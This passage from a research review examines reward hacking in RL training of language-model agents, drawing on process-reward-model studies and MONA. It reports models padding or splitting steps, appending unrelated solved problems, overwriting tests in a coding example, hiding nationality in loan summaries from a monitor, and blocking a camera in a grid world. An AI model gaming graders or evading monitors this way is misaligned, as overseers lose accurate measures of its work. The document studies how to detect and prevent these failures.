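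Correcting the critic's estimate for one state may not be enough, because training pushes the agent toward whichever states the critic overrates most at the time. Selecting the highest estimates creates a bias even if the critic's errors average zero across all states. For example, if ten approaches are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the approach with the highest estimate will be overrated by about 0.08 on average.

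Each case of reward hacking below involves a reward source that stayed fixed during training. In most cases, the developer added that source's scores to the reward or used them as the whole reward.

### Rewards that grow with the number of steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, adding a process reward model's score for every step to the reward for a right answer. The model did worse than one rewarded only for right answers, and its solutions filled up with steps containing a single word or an emoji.

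In one solution, the PRM gave sensible early steps more than 0.9 and filler such as "ready" only 0.1 to 0.2. Because the filler scores were still positive, each added filler step raised the solution's return, which reached 146.42. Low scores for bad steps are therefore not enough to prevent padding when the return is the sum of the step scores. The agent gains by adding steps if scores are positive on average and by leaving steps out if they are negative.

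A length penalty did not solve the problem: even with the penalty, correct solutions earned more reward after Gao and colleagues padded them with nonsense steps. Two other changes made training more stable for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so an extra step can never add reward. *Delta* uses the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps, which keeps the total bounded.

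Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a similar failure with a PRM that was trained on human labels and was good at finding errors for its time. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of its scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The PRM gave higher scores to steps that discussed the problem than to steps that tried to solve it, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them.

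PURE replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, and each later step gets zero. Ten good steps therefore get no higher a return than one, and a single bad step lowers the return of every step before it. Training with PURE on the PRM alone reached an average score of 48.3, the same as training on true answers. (The paper prints 49.3, but its five scores average 48.3.) On one of the tests, the PRM-based versions reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

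Taking the minimum stopped padding but gave the model an incentive to leave steps out. If the PRM wrongly marks down 10% of sound steps at random, a ten-step solution has a 35% chance of having no step marked down, compared with 90% for a one-step solution. At training step 270, the PRM's rewards rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had begun to give empty answers or write things like "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday". The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a polite opening gets a high score even if it is the whole answer.

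In another version, the model put its entire solution into one very long step. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the baseline, which penalised solutions with more steps even when their process reward was the same. A baseline is harmless only if it doesn't depend on the action, and this one depended on how many steps the model wrote.

Adding true answers for 10% of the problems prevented the collapse at step 270 and raised the average by 5.0 points to 53.3. Most of that gain is weak evidence, because 4.5 of the points come from the model solving nine more problems on one 40-problem test.

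Using true answers did not prevent every failure. In a separate run with a different 7-billion-parameter model and doubled process rewards, training collapsed at step 365. At step 361, the answer checker began accepting some long, highly repetitive solutions, and the model learned to repeat itself within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving these solutions no reward, but the model learned other forms of repetition that their repetition measure could not detect.

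### Splitting steps and adding solved problems

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used PRMs that write a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, tried several ways of turning the verdicts into rewards, and found a different exploit for each.

One reward was

0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the PRM accepts the solution, otherwise 0)

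Because this score is the share of steps that are correct, not a sum over steps, it can never exceed 1, but the model could still raise it by splitting easy steps. If two steps of a 19-step solution are wrong, the share of correct steps is 89%. Splitting the easy steps until the solution has 39 steps raises the share to 95% without fixing either mistake. Rahman and colleagues observed this kind of growth on one problem, where the solution went from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 at step 270, with simple additions spread over several steps.

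A second reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps. The model responded by putting the whole solution into one step, which then received full credit.

In the third exploit, the model attempted the assigned problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRMs scored the added problem and gave the solution full marks, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. This took 50–100 training steps with two PRMs and about 400 with a scorer that gave only a final verdict. The difference does not show that finer credit assignment speeds up reward hacking, because the model learned from a single verdict on the whole solution in all three cases.

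Format checks stopped this exploit. A solution earned a reward only if it had one answer section, one marked final result and nothing after the answer. With these checks, training with the better PRM averaged 47.4% on six tests, compared with 43.9% for training on true answers. A fixed scorer can therefore work well as a reward if the developer finds and blocks its exploits, at least for a training run of this length.

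Other strong PRMs have the same weakness. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained against them could earn near-perfect scores while solving fewer than 4% of problems.

### Thorough work that never gets finished

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found reward hacking in an agent whose process rewards could not accumulate. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 film-trailer production tasks, such as choosing shots, ordering them and adding sound. One language model judged each turn during training, and another helped score the finished work.

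GRPO supplied the credit for the outcome. To calculate the process credit for each turn, the developer took the turn's score, subtracted the average score for the same turn number in other runs of the task, and divided by the standard deviation. The process credit had a weight of 0.5. One version kept that weight for all 50 updates, and another gradually reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

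| Training | Average score | Score on sound and transitions | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Faded process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent looked at more images, reasoned longer and corrected itself more often, all of which the judge rewarded, but it often ran out of turns or tokens before delivering anything.

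Padding cannot explain this as it did for the mathematics models, because the average process credit at each turn number is zero. A more likely explanation is that checking another shot looks sensible when the judge evaluates it alone, even though a hundred such checks use up the budget. A value estimate that took the remaining budget into account would fall as the agent approached the limit.

Fading the weight kept much of the early benefit. The gain was largest on sound and transitions, the longest type of task, where runs averaged more than 60 turns under outcome-only training. On the three shorter types, the faded version performed about the same as outcome-only training, averaging 0.568 against 0.559.

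The size of these differences is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues tested each agent four times on 81 tasks, which reduces noise from testing but does not measure how much results vary between training runs. They also saw the fixed-weight version fail before choosing when to fade the weight, and a developer with a new task would not know the right moment in advance.

### An accurate value of a flawed reward

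In all these cases, the scorer scored the work incorrectly. Reward hacking can also occur with perfect value estimates if the outcome reward is flawed.

Suppose the grader runs whatever tests it finds in the coding agent's folder. Early in a run, the agent can make the test file writable, and in some runs it later overwrites the tests. Making the file writable raises the chance of passing from 0.50 to 0.60. An exact critic correctly gives this step a credit of +0.10, the same as careful work in the original example.

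Outcome-only training gives this step the same credit on average, but with far more noise. The agent would have to take the step about 96 times for its average credit to be two standard errors from zero. With exact values and no luck in the step, it would have to take it only once. The credit also grows as the agent gets better at the exploit. If it overwrote the tests every time it could, the state would be worth 1 and the early step would earn up to +0.50.

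In theory, finer-grained credit should help agents learn exploits faster for the same reason that it helps them learn real skills faster. No experiment seems to have tested this directly. To do so, researchers would need to train some agents with outcome-only credit and others with step-level credit, using the same flawed grader with an exploit that takes several steps, and record how soon each group discovers the exploit.

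The nearest evidence comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which studies exploits in which an early step enables a later one to earn reward. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be. Earlier steps get no credit for later rewards, so the agent has no incentive to prepare an exploit unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

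They compared this with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- In a programming task, a language model wrote tests and then code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training led to tests so simple that bad code passed. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, thorough tests.
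- In a loan task, a model summarised an application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision from the summary. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision. Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in the wording of the summary, which a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality.
- In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole. Ordinary training with a long enough planning horizon led it to block a camera with one box so that it could score with both. MONA prevented this.

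A further test on the loan task replaced the overseer's approval with a kind of Monte Carlo estimate. A frozen model finished each run from the agent's summary, and the result became the reward for writing that summary. The exploit came back, this time because the agent hid the nationality in the summary's tone and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone. An estimate of later results can therefore reward an agent for setting up an exploit even when the agent never trains on the later step. The test doesn't establish whether the agent learns the exploit faster this way than with outcome-only credit.

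### Testing the remedies

A wrong baseline needs no special remedy beyond a better estimate. The other problems respond differently to the same measures:

| Remedy | Overrated states when λ is low | Inflated step rewards | Exploits that the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the scorer on current runs | Corrects them | Helps if the new labels mark down the filler | Makes credit for the exploit more exact |
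| Reward changes, not levels | Not enough alone | Stops loops and padding | No effect |
| Tie the reward to real outcomes | Corrects them over time | Limits the gain | No effect |
| Use approval instead of outcomes (MONA) | Cannot correct errors in the approval | Removes the gain from extra steps, but not from overrated ones | Removes the incentive to prepare them |

Retraining needs labels from outside the scorer, such as real outcomes or human judgments. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide which of two answers is better and to explain why. With only two choices, a model can easily be right by luck, and 20–30% of correct decisions came with a flawed explanation. A second model scored the explanations by predicting how well they would match human ones. Its predictions became less accurate as the first model changed,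 so the team kept updating it during training. This worked about as well as having human explanations for all the data.

The same method ties the process reward to the outcome. A wrong decision scores 0 however good its explanation is, while a right one scores 1 plus a bonus for a good explanation. The bonus is limited, which prevents padding, but it can still reward the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues avoided measuring the share of human criticisms that an explanation covered, because this tended to cause reward hacking. A model could presumably raise that share by listing every criticism it could think of.

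Fading out the process reward also leaves the outcome as the deciding reward, but the agent may keep habits it learned earlier. The video-editing agent trained this way still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained on outcomes alone, and it hit a limit in 6.2% of runs, compared with 0.3%. Some of the extra calls may have been useful, since it also scored higher.

MONA conflicts with most of the other remedies because retraining on results and tying rewards to outcomes both use information that MONA's approval has to exclude. A developer should rely on outcomes if the outcome reward is reliable and the step scores are doubtful. Approval may be safer if agents can fool the outcome reward with plans that no overseer would recognise, even though MONA has no way to correct mistaken approvals.

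MONA does not prevent exploits that take one step, such as code that checks for the expected test inputs and returns the stored answers. It also rules out good plans whose value no overseer can foresee, so an agent trained with it should earn less measured reward than one trained the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Their language model experiments had only two steps and do not show how much capability an agent would lose over 60 turns.

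### What to monitor

Most of the failures above appeared in ordinary training records before or as performance collapsed. A developer can look for these signs:

- The process reward rises while the outcome reward levels off or falls, as in the video-editing runs after update 30 and the PURE run at step 270.
- The number of steps, tokens or tool calls changes quickly in either direction. Solutions can grow to hundreds of filler steps or shrink to one step or none.
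- More runs hit a turn or token limit.
- Successful runs become long or repetitive. Before the collapse at step 365, repetition was common among failed solutions but absent from successful ones, so an average over all runs would have hidden the change.
- The critic's predictions exceed the actual success rate in the states that the agent has started to visit more often.
- The reward in training rises but the score from a separate grader does not. The developer must keep this grader out of training, or the agent may learn to exploit it too.

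Only the separate grader is likely to expose an exploit that the training grader accepts every time. Someone also has to check these records often and save earlier versions of the agent, because the PURE model collapsed after only five updates.
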